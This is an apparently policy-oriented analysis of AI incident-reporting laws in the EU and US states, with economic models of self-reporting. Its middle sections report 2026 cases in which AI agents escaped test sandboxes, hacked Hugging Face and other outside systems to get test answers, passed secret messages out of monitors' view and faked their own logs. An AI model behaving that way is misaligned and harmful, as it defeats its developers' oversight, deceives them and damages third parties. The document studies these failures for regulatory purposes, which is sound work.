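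On November 4, 2025, the Commission published a template for these reports. Its fields follow Commitment 9, and companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* (2025). act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that submitting a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should ease companies' fear of liability a little, but it does not give them immunity, because the facts in a report may still show that they broke the law. The commentary also stresses that a company must track information before any harm occurs, or it will lose key evidence.

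After OpenAI filed a report in 2026, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about the measures a company intended to take, The Next Web reported.

### Models that never reach the market

Unlike California's SB 53, the AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, and lawyers disagree about whether its notification duty covers a model that a company tests or uses internally but has never released. Pistillo (2025) calls this an open question in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research.

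Much of the AI Act's text suggests that its obligations do not cover general-purpose AI models before they are placed on the market. The Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union," which means supplying them there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. The definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 99*, also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* adds that the obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

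Yet the case for coverage also starts with Recital 97. It exempts a company's own model from the obligations if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the next sentence, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations." The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly denies the internal-use exemption to such models. But the Commission was describing a model that its provider had built into an AI system and then sold or put into service, which differs considerably from a model still in testing. A company also puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use "in the Union," so a developer whose staff in Dublin use the model every day is easier to bring under the Act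 than one whose staff are all in California.

The Commission's guidelines also count a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A coding model that maintains the software behind a chatbot sold in Europe might qualify. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

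Those who argue that the Act covers unreleased models can also cite the Commission's statement to Soares that duties to manage a model's systemic risk run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement." Pistillo warns against reading too much into this kind of language, because what a provider must do before releasing a covered model is a separate question from whether the Act covers a model that will never be released. The distinction is sound in theory but hard to apply to a reporting deadline, since a company may not have decided within five days of a breach whether to release the model.

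Pistillo's memorandum tries to reconcile the provisions by reading Article 2(8) to exclude only activity that precedes any deployment, whether internal or external. On this reading, the Act applies once a company starts using a system, even if only its own staff use it, unless the company developed the system solely for scientific research and development. The reading works well for AI systems, because a company can put a system into service for its own use. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing on the market, and Apollo Research acknowledges in its summary that some uncertainty remains there.

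It is harder still to say whether the exclusion in Article 2(8) covers a model that escapes from a test. The exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions," and MLex (2026) reported that it was unclear how this applied to a model that left a supposedly contained environment and affected real systems. One could argue that a test is taking place in real world conditions once the model is attacking another company's servers. The counterargument is that the phrase refers to tests that a company chooses to run in the real world, not to tests that it failed to contain.

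The Commission has taken a middle position. An unnamed official said it would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and affected the EU market (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, relayed in Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). The Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service. Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better, because the definitions depend on whether a company supplied the model, and harm to a European customer is not supply. The Commission's position makes more sense as policy, since the customer suffers the same harm whether or not the model was for sale. Bastians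 and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that OpenAI had to report its models' July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, an AI platform, but that the duty might not cover future incidents.

As written, the duty probably covers an unreleased model that helps run a product sold in Europe, and it may cover one that staff in the EU use for real work. It probably does not cover a model that has only been in testing, even if it escapes. Signatories are less able to rely on this gap because Commitment 9 concerns serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle." Until the Court of Justice rules, each company's lawyers must decide whether an incident with an unreleased model requires a report, a kind of choice that automatic notification is supposed to remove.

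### What the AI Office can do after a report

The AI Office does not have to do anything when it receives a report, whereas Article 73 gives national authorities seven days to act. The AI Office does have much stronger powers than Cal OES, and it has been able to use them since August 2, 2026.

The office can first demand documents and information under Article 91. If the answers don't satisfy it, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can ask the provider under Article 93 to take measures, which according to Soares include restricting the model's availability in the EU, withdrawing it or recalling it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, far above the maximum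 per violation in any of the three states.

A company can also be fined for supplying incomplete information or refusing corrective measures, according to The Next Web. If a company's report leaves out information, the office can formally request it, and the company risks a fine if its answer is incomplete. The office has already begun sending requests, including to OpenAI and Anthropic after incidents in the summer of 2026.

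Market restrictions are less effective against a model that was never on the market, and Soares found experts divided over whether the office can use its powers on such models. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can also say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit wants regulators to specify the safeguards they could require, such as limits on a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem.

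The office also has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the legal powers are sufficient but wants the Commission to give the office the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately.

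## How the duties worked in the AI incidents of 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, California's SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the AI Office was three weeks away from gaining its enforcement powers. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. That breach and several others that came to light over the next two months were the first real test of the new reporting duties. In most of these cases, the public learned what had happened from the victim, outside researchers, or a voluntary disclosure by the company.

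### What happened at Hugging Face, and who knew when

OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems so that the test would be accurate, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. It had also confined them to a sandbox, a closed computing environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software. The agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own, got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

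They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. No one was physically injured.

The signs went back two months. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), starts on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared internal software service. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but the notes grew into a message board. On May 26 an agent used the same service to reach the internet, and in late May an internal team saw both behaviors. Axios reported that on June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, that responders traced it to the message board,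 and that the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

The agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4. Security staff opened an incident the next day, rebuilt the service and let testing resume. The leaders handling the incident did not know the message board existed. By July 8 the agents had built a new board and were back on the internet, and by July 11 they were running code at Hugging Face.

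Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and published an account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it had told law enforcement. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* says that OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity in its own network. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realized that both companies were investigating the same attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that OpenAI disclosed the connection publicly on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

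### Whether California's duty applied

Three of California's four categories of critical safety incident did not apply to the breach, because they require an injury, a death or damage on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers deception. In July, Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, examined each of its conditions and concluded that the breach arguably fell outside it. Some of the evidence that has come out since then suggests otherwise.

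The first condition is that the model deceived its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. Arnold and Llerena suggested that the agents may instead have simply used every available means to finish the task. Public reporting in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide anything.

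On August 26 two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation that OpenAI had allowed them to carry out. The agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to a summary in Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents probably met this condition, but a company lawyer could dispute this. OpenAI describes agents that reasoned at length about how an automated grader would judge them, and an agent that fakes a log to satisfy a grader is deceiving its developer but not necessarily trying to escape monitoring.

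The behavior must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED read this exception broadly, writing that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read it more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skill on a set task in a controlled environment, not to make models deceive their developer or attack a real company. Their reading fits the wording better, since the exception covers only tests aimed at the deception itself. OpenAI's timeline also weakens the broad reading, because the message board began in training runs, where the exception does not obviously apply.

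Arnold and Llerena thought the last condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, was the hardest to meet. Better hacking ability makes the possible consequences of an agent's actions more severe, but so do most improvements in AI models. A breach with limited financial damage is also far less serious than mass injury or a billion dollars in losses.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes models that carry out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight or evade their developer's control, and these agents did both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But the definition also requires a foreseeable risk of harm on an enormous scale, and these agents were trying to get test answers. A company could therefore decide in good faith that the incident met the definition or that it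 didn't.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. He spoke sixteen days before METR and Redwood published their findings. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

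That describes the statute correctly but doesn't answer the criticism. In this case the company's own models escaped its control and did the breaking in. Critics were not asking for California to be told about every criminal who breaks into an AI company. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53."

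Suppose the agents' behavior had qualified. The value of the duty would then have depended on the date of discovery:

| If OpenAI discovered the incident on | California's 15 days end | A 72-hour limit ends |
|---|---|---|
| June 27, when responders traced an alert to the message board | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 5, when security staff opened an incident | July 20 | July 8 |
| July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to Hugging Face | August 4 | July 23 |

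The agents first obtained Hugging Face credentials on July 10. Under California's deadline, a report about the June alert could have arrived when the agents were already spreading through the company's servers. Under the 72-hour limit that New York and Illinois have adopted, officials would have received the report ten days before the agents obtained the credentials. But the shorter limit would have helped only if the on-call staff who let the test continue had concluded that they were seeing a critical safety incident. Even then, SB 53 gave Cal OES no power to stop the test.

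### The report to Brussels

Euractiv found that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch think OpenAI had to report it, while cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* finds no clear duty to do so, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal.

GPT-5.6 Sol was involved as well as the unreleased model, and OpenAI does not describe Sol as internal-only. Agents running Sol copied some private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. This gives the duty a stronger basis than it would have had if the unreleased model had acted alone.

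If the Code of Practice's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches applied, and OpenAI learned of its models' role on July 20, its first report was due on July 25. The AI Office could not yet have fined the company for missing that deadline. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to a Bloomberg report that KQED cites.

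### The German wiki, RubyGems and the Medicare portal

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach a day after working it out. Other incidents from the same spring and early summer took much longer to become public.

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI agents had taken over DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The Next Web reported that the agents had used the site for two months to pass messages to one another. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed the episode and acknowledged that it had not made it public. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to Reuters reporting cited by The Next Web.

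Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident to the EU. The Next Web, relying on Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI sent an incident report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on September 18 that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Regnier's confirmation is the more direct evidence, so a report probably exists.

The date of OpenAI's report to the Commission matters a good deal. If OpenAI filed it when its leaders first learned of the takeover, the duty may have worked out of public view. If it filed after September 4, the report covered something the Commission could already have read about in the news.

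OpenAI could also argue that it was not required to report to anyone. The EU definition of a serious incident depends on harm, and no one has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable damage. On that view the filing was a precaution, and the company would deserve credit for it if it came early.

The case of RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, followed a week later. Independent security researchers reported on September 11 that OpenAI agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the rest. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report.

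Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. The narrow interpretation is right if OpenAI's account is true, since fetching public files harms nobody. It is defensible even if the researchers are right, because a failed attempt to exploit a flaw may do no damage. The AI Office has to determine which account is true, and a formal report would have given it a starting point for doing so.

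In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

Neither the state laws nor the AI Act required OpenAI to notify the Australian government. Ordinary reports under these laws go only to state or European officials, even if an agent breaks into a computer elsewhere.

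### Anthropic and Meta

Other developers besides OpenAI had similar incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes a case in which a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Axios reported that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

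Both companies made their disclosures in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The attack may have prompted them to search their records, or they may have found it easier to disclose after a rival had done so. In July, KQED had listed Meta among the developers that had not reported anything similar, and warned that such incidents could still have happened at those companies. Meta's later disclosure confirmed this. The total number of such incidents across the industry is still unknown.

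An earlier Anthropic case shows how the evaluation exception can complicate the duty to notify. According to KQED, an early version of the company's Mythos model escaped from a closed system in April after a researcher dared it to, then reached the wider internet. Anthropic could argue that the exception applies because the test was designed to elicit an escape, even though the model went beyond what the researcher had asked.

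### Which judgments failed

Each of the four judgments that a duty to report leaves to managers went wrong in at least one of the 2026 cases.

A notification deadline that starts at discovery does not begin until someone notices the incident, and OpenAI often did not notice what its agents were doing. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion, and outside researchers revealed the wiki and RubyGems episodes. Yet some of the evidence was in OpenAI's own records. When the company reviewed a training run with improved monitors, it found that agents had probed their surroundings and contacted one another without permission increasingly often as the run went on.

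Staff sometimes noticed a problem but failed to classify it correctly. In late May and again on June 27, people at OpenAI saw the message board but did not treat it as a serious loss of control. By July 5 the company had most of the facts it needed, but the leaders running the security response did not have them. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," according to Axios. Such failures can happen without bad faith, because an engineer who sees a crashed server tends to treat it as a server problem.

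The Medicare case is the clearest example of a late report, because the government learned of the breach at least two months after it happened. If OpenAI did not know in June what its agent had done, part of that delay may have been a failure to notice the breach rather than a failure to report it. The wiki case is easier to judge. If OpenAI's leaders knew about it for more than two weeks before September 5, even the longest deadline in the Code of Practice would have passed before the company said anything in public.

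OpenAI also gave little detail at first. Its first public statement, on July 21, named one of the models and said the company had reduced the models' refusals to hack. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). The full technical report came five weeks after that. METR and Redwood could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, Mission Local reported. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said this left open what OpenAI knew and when.

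OpenAI's first public statement already covered most of the four brief facts that SB 53 requires in a report, so a report under that law would not have supplied the missing information.

### What followed, and what caused it

After the breach, OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, tightened the isolation of its test environments and put more computing power into monitoring what its models write while reasoning. Its systems will alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and work will pause automatically if the problem remains unresolved, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

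OpenAI attributes the new safeguards to the incident and to the capabilities of Astra, a model it was about to release. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, chief executive Sam Altman gave a related reason for slowing training, saying that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment." Neither OpenAI nor Altman mentions a regulator in these explanations. The company had begun stopping the tests on July 19, before it knew that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

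Governments mostly acted after companies disclosed incidents by choice, or after journalists and researchers forced them to. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to develop new safety plans amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state alleges the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security practices and that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products were. Neither allegation depends on OpenAI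 having failed to file a report.

Of the official responses, the AI Office's information requests came closest to relying on notification. On October 14, Euronews reported that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny relayed that the office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the conduct at all.

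OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach, and its report may have informed the office's questions. But the breach had been front-page news since July, so the office would have known about it anyway. The office's power to demand answers mattered more here than the duty to notify. If the answers lead either company to change something, the notice might have contributed.

OpenAI's new framework for reporting misaligned behavior is another candidate. The company promised the framework on September 5, the day after the researchers published their findings on the wiki, and released it on September 16 along with further cases, Euractiv reported. Given the dates, exposure by the researchers is the most likely cause.

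No change in conduct during 2026 can be confidently credited to a mandatory notice, but the duties may still have had an effect. A company may have tightened its monitoring because it expected to have to report, or disclosed early because a regulator would find out eventually. Because California's reports are confidential, a report that led a developer to quietly fix a problem would leave no public trace before 2027. The known cases mostly involve public failures, so they are a poor sample for judging a confidential system. They are better evidence of gaps in the reporting triggers, which officials confirmed openly.

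### Proposals to widen the duties

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct "that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information, The Next Web reported. They would also have to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

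The request drew suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. Kimura argued that the extra staff and monitoring would burden smaller developers and protect OpenAI from competition, although he also thought the protections might be necessary. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that early-stage companies often can't absorb such costs. This is a good objection to compulsory monitoring, which is expensive. It is a much weaker objection to requiring companies to report more incidents, since a short notice costs little once a company knows what happened.

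Arnold and Llerena would widen the trigger further to include theft of a model or loss of control over one, even if nobody gets hurt, and events likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Their examples are unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Short notices could cover this wide class, while the narrow categories in today's laws could trigger fuller disclosures. They also want agencies to have the power to adjust the rules and investigate.

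The difference between the two proposals shows up when one applies them to the cases, treating OpenAI's wording as if it were a trigger for reports:

| Incident | OpenAI's wording | Arnold and Llerena's trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Covered | Covered |
| Agents' breach of OpenAI's own systems | Not covered, since no third party was involved | Covered as a security failure |
| German wiki | Probably not covered, since no one has shown a loss of confidential information | Covered as unexpected behavior |
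| RubyGems | Depends on whose account is right | Probably covered |
| Medicare portal | Covered if the agent could reach confidential data | Covered |

The wider trigger covers more events, but it brings back a judgment that automatic notification is meant to remove. Someone at the company must decide whether an event was unexpected or would change an official's mind, and the people best placed to know may not want to report it. Lawmakers could leave less room for this by tying the trigger to an observable fact, for instance by requiring a notice whenever a model reaches a network from which its developer had tried to exclude it. Such a rule would have applied in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents on the internet. It would also produce many trivial reports for Cal OES staff to read.

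Arnold and Llerena also suggest other ways to limit the burden. Companies could report many events periodically rather than urgently, and anonymize or combine some of the reports. For incidents still under way, they could send a simple notice first and the details later. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty applies only when a company carries out a risk assessment, companies will have a reason to skip assessments unless the law sets minimum requirements for them.

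State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. It is impossible to know whether auditors would have spotted the message board in May, but they would at least have had a reason to ask about it.

On November 18, California's government also published recommendations to widen incident reporting, set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Independent testing could help detect incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed, and a shutdown power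 would let officials act on an urgent report. A week before the recommendations, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) had also urged California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

These are recommendations, and most would need legislation. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI developers, wants Newsom to call a special session or use existing powers before then.

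## What economic models predict about self-reporting

The 2026 incidents left open whether a legal duty to report will make a reluctant company do so. Economists have studied that question since the early 1990s, mostly for polluters, banks and hacked companies. Their models assume that a company does whatever costs it least. Real companies are more complicated, but the models help show how large a penalty must be to make a company report, and what can go wrong once it is that large.

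### Why a company that reports must pay less

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts with an authority that inspects companies at random. An inspection always reveals whether a company has done something harmful, and if it has, the company pays a fine. If the chance of inspection is 20% and the fine is $10 million, causing harm costs a company $2 million on average, so it will go ahead only if it gains at least that much.

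Suppose a company that causes harm can report itself, pay a fixed sum and avoid inspection, while one that stays silent still faces an expected penalty of $2 million. If the fixed sum is $3 million, no company reports. If it is $1 million, every offender reports, but causing harm has become cheaper, so more companies will do it. If it is $2 million or just under, offenders report and the incentive to cause harm is unchanged.

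Self-reporting reduces enforcement costs. Suppose 30 out of 100 companies cause harm and an authority inspects 20% of companies that haven't reported themselves. Without self-reporting, it inspects 20 companies. If the 30 report themselves, it inspects only 14 of the other 70. Kaplow and Shavell's central result is that self-reporting can always produce the same behavior for less money in this way, as long as reports cost little to process. With a 20% chance of inspection, an inspection must cost more than four times as much as processing a report. AI regulators would easily meet that condition, since reading a short form costs far less than examining a frontier developer.

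In the standard model, self-reporting by itself makes no company safer, but the authority could improve safety by spending the money it saves on more inspections. Self-reporting also works only if the 14 inspections continue, because a company would otherwise risk nothing by staying silent. *Creating incentives for industry self-policing* (2000), which evaluates a US environmental program, likewise concludes that self-policing reduces inspection costs but cannot eliminate them. California's SB 53 does not require anyone to inspect developers that report nothing, so a silent developer mainly risks exposure by an employee, a victim or an outside researcher.

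The prediction changes if someone can still limit the damage after the event. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) considers firms that can clean up after an incident. Firms that report always clean up, whereas those that stay silent clean up only if the authority catches them. Reporting then reduces harm even if it prevents no incidents. For example, people whose passwords are stolen can change them as soon as they learn of the theft. The state AI laws secure this benefit only if the developer, or somebody it tells, acts to limit the damage.

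### How large the penalty for silence must be

A similar comparison applies to an AI developer that has discovered a reportable event. Let *r* be everything that reporting costs it, such as lawyers' fees, staff time, the regulator's questions and perhaps a delayed launch. Let *q* be the chance that the event comes out anyway if the company hides it, and *s* the added penalty for having stayed silent. Exposure brings *r* as well, because the regulator then asks the same questions. Silence therefore costs *q*(*r* + *s*) on average, and a company that minimizes cost reports when

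*r* ≤ *q*(*r* + *s*), or equivalently *r* ≤ *qs*/(1 − *q*).

The right-hand side is the most that reporting can cost before not reporting becomes cheaper. The table shows this limit for penalties of $1 million and $3 million, the lowest and highest maximums in the three state laws.

| Chance that a hidden event comes out | Limit if the penalty is $1 million | Limit if the penalty is $3 million |
|---|---|---|
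| 10% | about $111,000 | about $333,000 |
| 50% | $1 million | $3 million |
| 90% | $9 million | $27 million |

These limits are low for companies of this size. The smallest "large" frontier developer takes in almost $10 million a week. If a report would cost it $10 million by delaying a product, a $1 million penalty makes reporting the cheaper option only if the chance of exposure is at least 91%, and a $3 million penalty only if it is at least 77%. The European maximum is much higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which would outweigh a €10 million reporting cost even if the chance of exposure were only 2%, though the Commission may never impose anything close to the maximum for a late report.

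The state penalties look more adequate if reporting is cheap, and confidentiality makes it cheaper because customers can't react to a report they never hear about. If the event becomes public another way, customers react whether or not the company told the state, so their reaction doesn't affect whether reporting is worthwhile. A short confidential notice might cost a company tens of thousands of dollars in legal work. A $1 million penalty would then be enough to motivate reporting at a 10% chance of exposure, provided the notice didn't lead to anything more expensive.

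Two features of the state laws weaken the incentive further. First, to obtain a penalty, the attorney general must show that the event was reportable, which is hard when the definition depends on "materially increased" risk. If the attorney general would succeed half the time, the expected penalty falls from $1 million to $500,000, and the limit at a 10% chance of exposure falls to about $56,000. Second, developers below the revenue threshold face no civil penalty. Their limit is zero at any chance of exposure, so the model predicts that they will report only when they gain from it.

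Lawmakers can also encourage reporting by treating firms that report more leniently. Kaplow and Shavell thought that the discounts for confessing were often too small in practice, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that reporting systems may work better with safe harbors, which shield reporters from some penalties. But leniency can go too far, as the $1 million confession showed. In data on US states from 1989 to 2003, Guerrero and Innes found that limited protections for firms that audited themselves tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity raised it. Stafford's *Self-policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* models a different reward, gentler inspections in future. In the model, this reward leads firms to look for and disclose accidental violations, but under some conditions they also put less effort into complying.

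### The incentive not to look

All of this assumes that the company knows about the event. If there is a 20% chance that one has occurred unnoticed, and reporting it would cost $500,000, then looking for it adds an expected $100,000 to the company's costs, on top of the price of the monitoring. (The figure is slightly lower if some unnoticed events would come out anyway.) A company still has good reasons to look, since a model that evades its controls may do it great damage, but the duty to report weakens the incentive. A larger penalty for failing to report doesn't help if it applies only to companies that have discovered something.

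The Coors Brewing Company paid for an environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was giving off illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although regulators would never have known of the violations without the company's review. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) use this case as the starting point for a formal model in *Environmental Self-Auditing*.

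In one model, a firm does not know how much harm it is causing. It can pay to investigate and then decide whether to fix what it finds. An investigation creates documents and informs employees, so the regulator becomes more likely to discover any harm the firm leaves unfixed. Suppose the harm is $1 million, and the regulator's chance of discovering it is 50% if the firm has investigated and 25% if it hasn't. With a fine of $2 million, a firm that has investigated expects to pay $1 million if it doesn't fix the problem, which gives it the right incentive to fix it. But a firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $500,000, so firms investigate too little.

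Pfaff and Sanchirico propose larger fines for firms that have not investigated. In this example, such a firm would face a $4 million fine, so that both firms expect to pay $1 million. The firm that investigated gets the lower fine whether or not it disclosed or fixed anything. The US Environmental Protection Agency's policy at the time was stricter. It waived the part of a fine that reflects a violation's gravity only if the firm found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60, among other conditions.

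A regulator can see how a violation came to light, but usually not how hard the firm looked for it. In Pfaff and Sanchirico's example, the regulator catches 30% of firms that investigated themselves and 15% of those that didn't. It finds a revealing internal document in 70% of cases in the first group and 20% in the second. If it fines a firm one and a third times the harm when there is a document and eight times the harm when there is none, every firm's expected fine equals the harm it caused. (The article prints "one-third," but its arithmetic requires one and a third.) For AI developers, this would mean more lenient treatment when officials find alarm logs and investigation notes than when they find none. Prosecutors are inclined to do the opposite, because a file of ignored warnings looks worse than an empty one.

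Disclosure could also serve as evidence that a firm had looked for violations, but Pfaff and Sanchirico are wary of it because firms might confess to small violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a related problem in cyber insurance, where forensic findings are suppressed because they could become evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to think AI will be immune.

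A more direct remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. The expected penalty for not monitoring must then exceed what a company saves. If monitoring costs $200,000 and the expected cost of reporting what it reveals is $100,000, a company saves $300,000 by not monitoring. A $1 million penalty deters this only if the chance of being caught is at least 30%. An annual audit like the one Illinois will require could plausibly achieve that.

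The closest model to an AI notification duty comes from computer security. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015) models companies that must report breaches to an authority, which audits them and penalizes unreported breaches. The audits can't distinguish a company that hid a breach from one that never noticed it. Even under optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help other companies, the model predicts that a regulator may struggle to set sanctions at a level that leaves society better off.

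Penalizing ignorance can also distort how companies spend money. A second model, from *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2015), separates spending on detecting breaches from spending on preventing them. In it, companies under a reporting duty spend too much on detection and too little on prevention, though some enforcement practices may shift spending toward prevention. Under other conditions, the duty increases welfare. A monitoring requirement for AI developers could have the same drawback if it led them to hire people to watch alarms rather than to secure test environments.

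### When reports stop informing

If penalties for not reporting are high enough, a regulator may receive too many reports. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a bank that must report suspicious transfers. The bank can pay to monitor a transfer, which gives it imperfect evidence of whether the money is being laundered, and then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank reported but not why, and decides how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine if the government proves money laundering that the bank did not report, but nothing for reporting an innocent customer.

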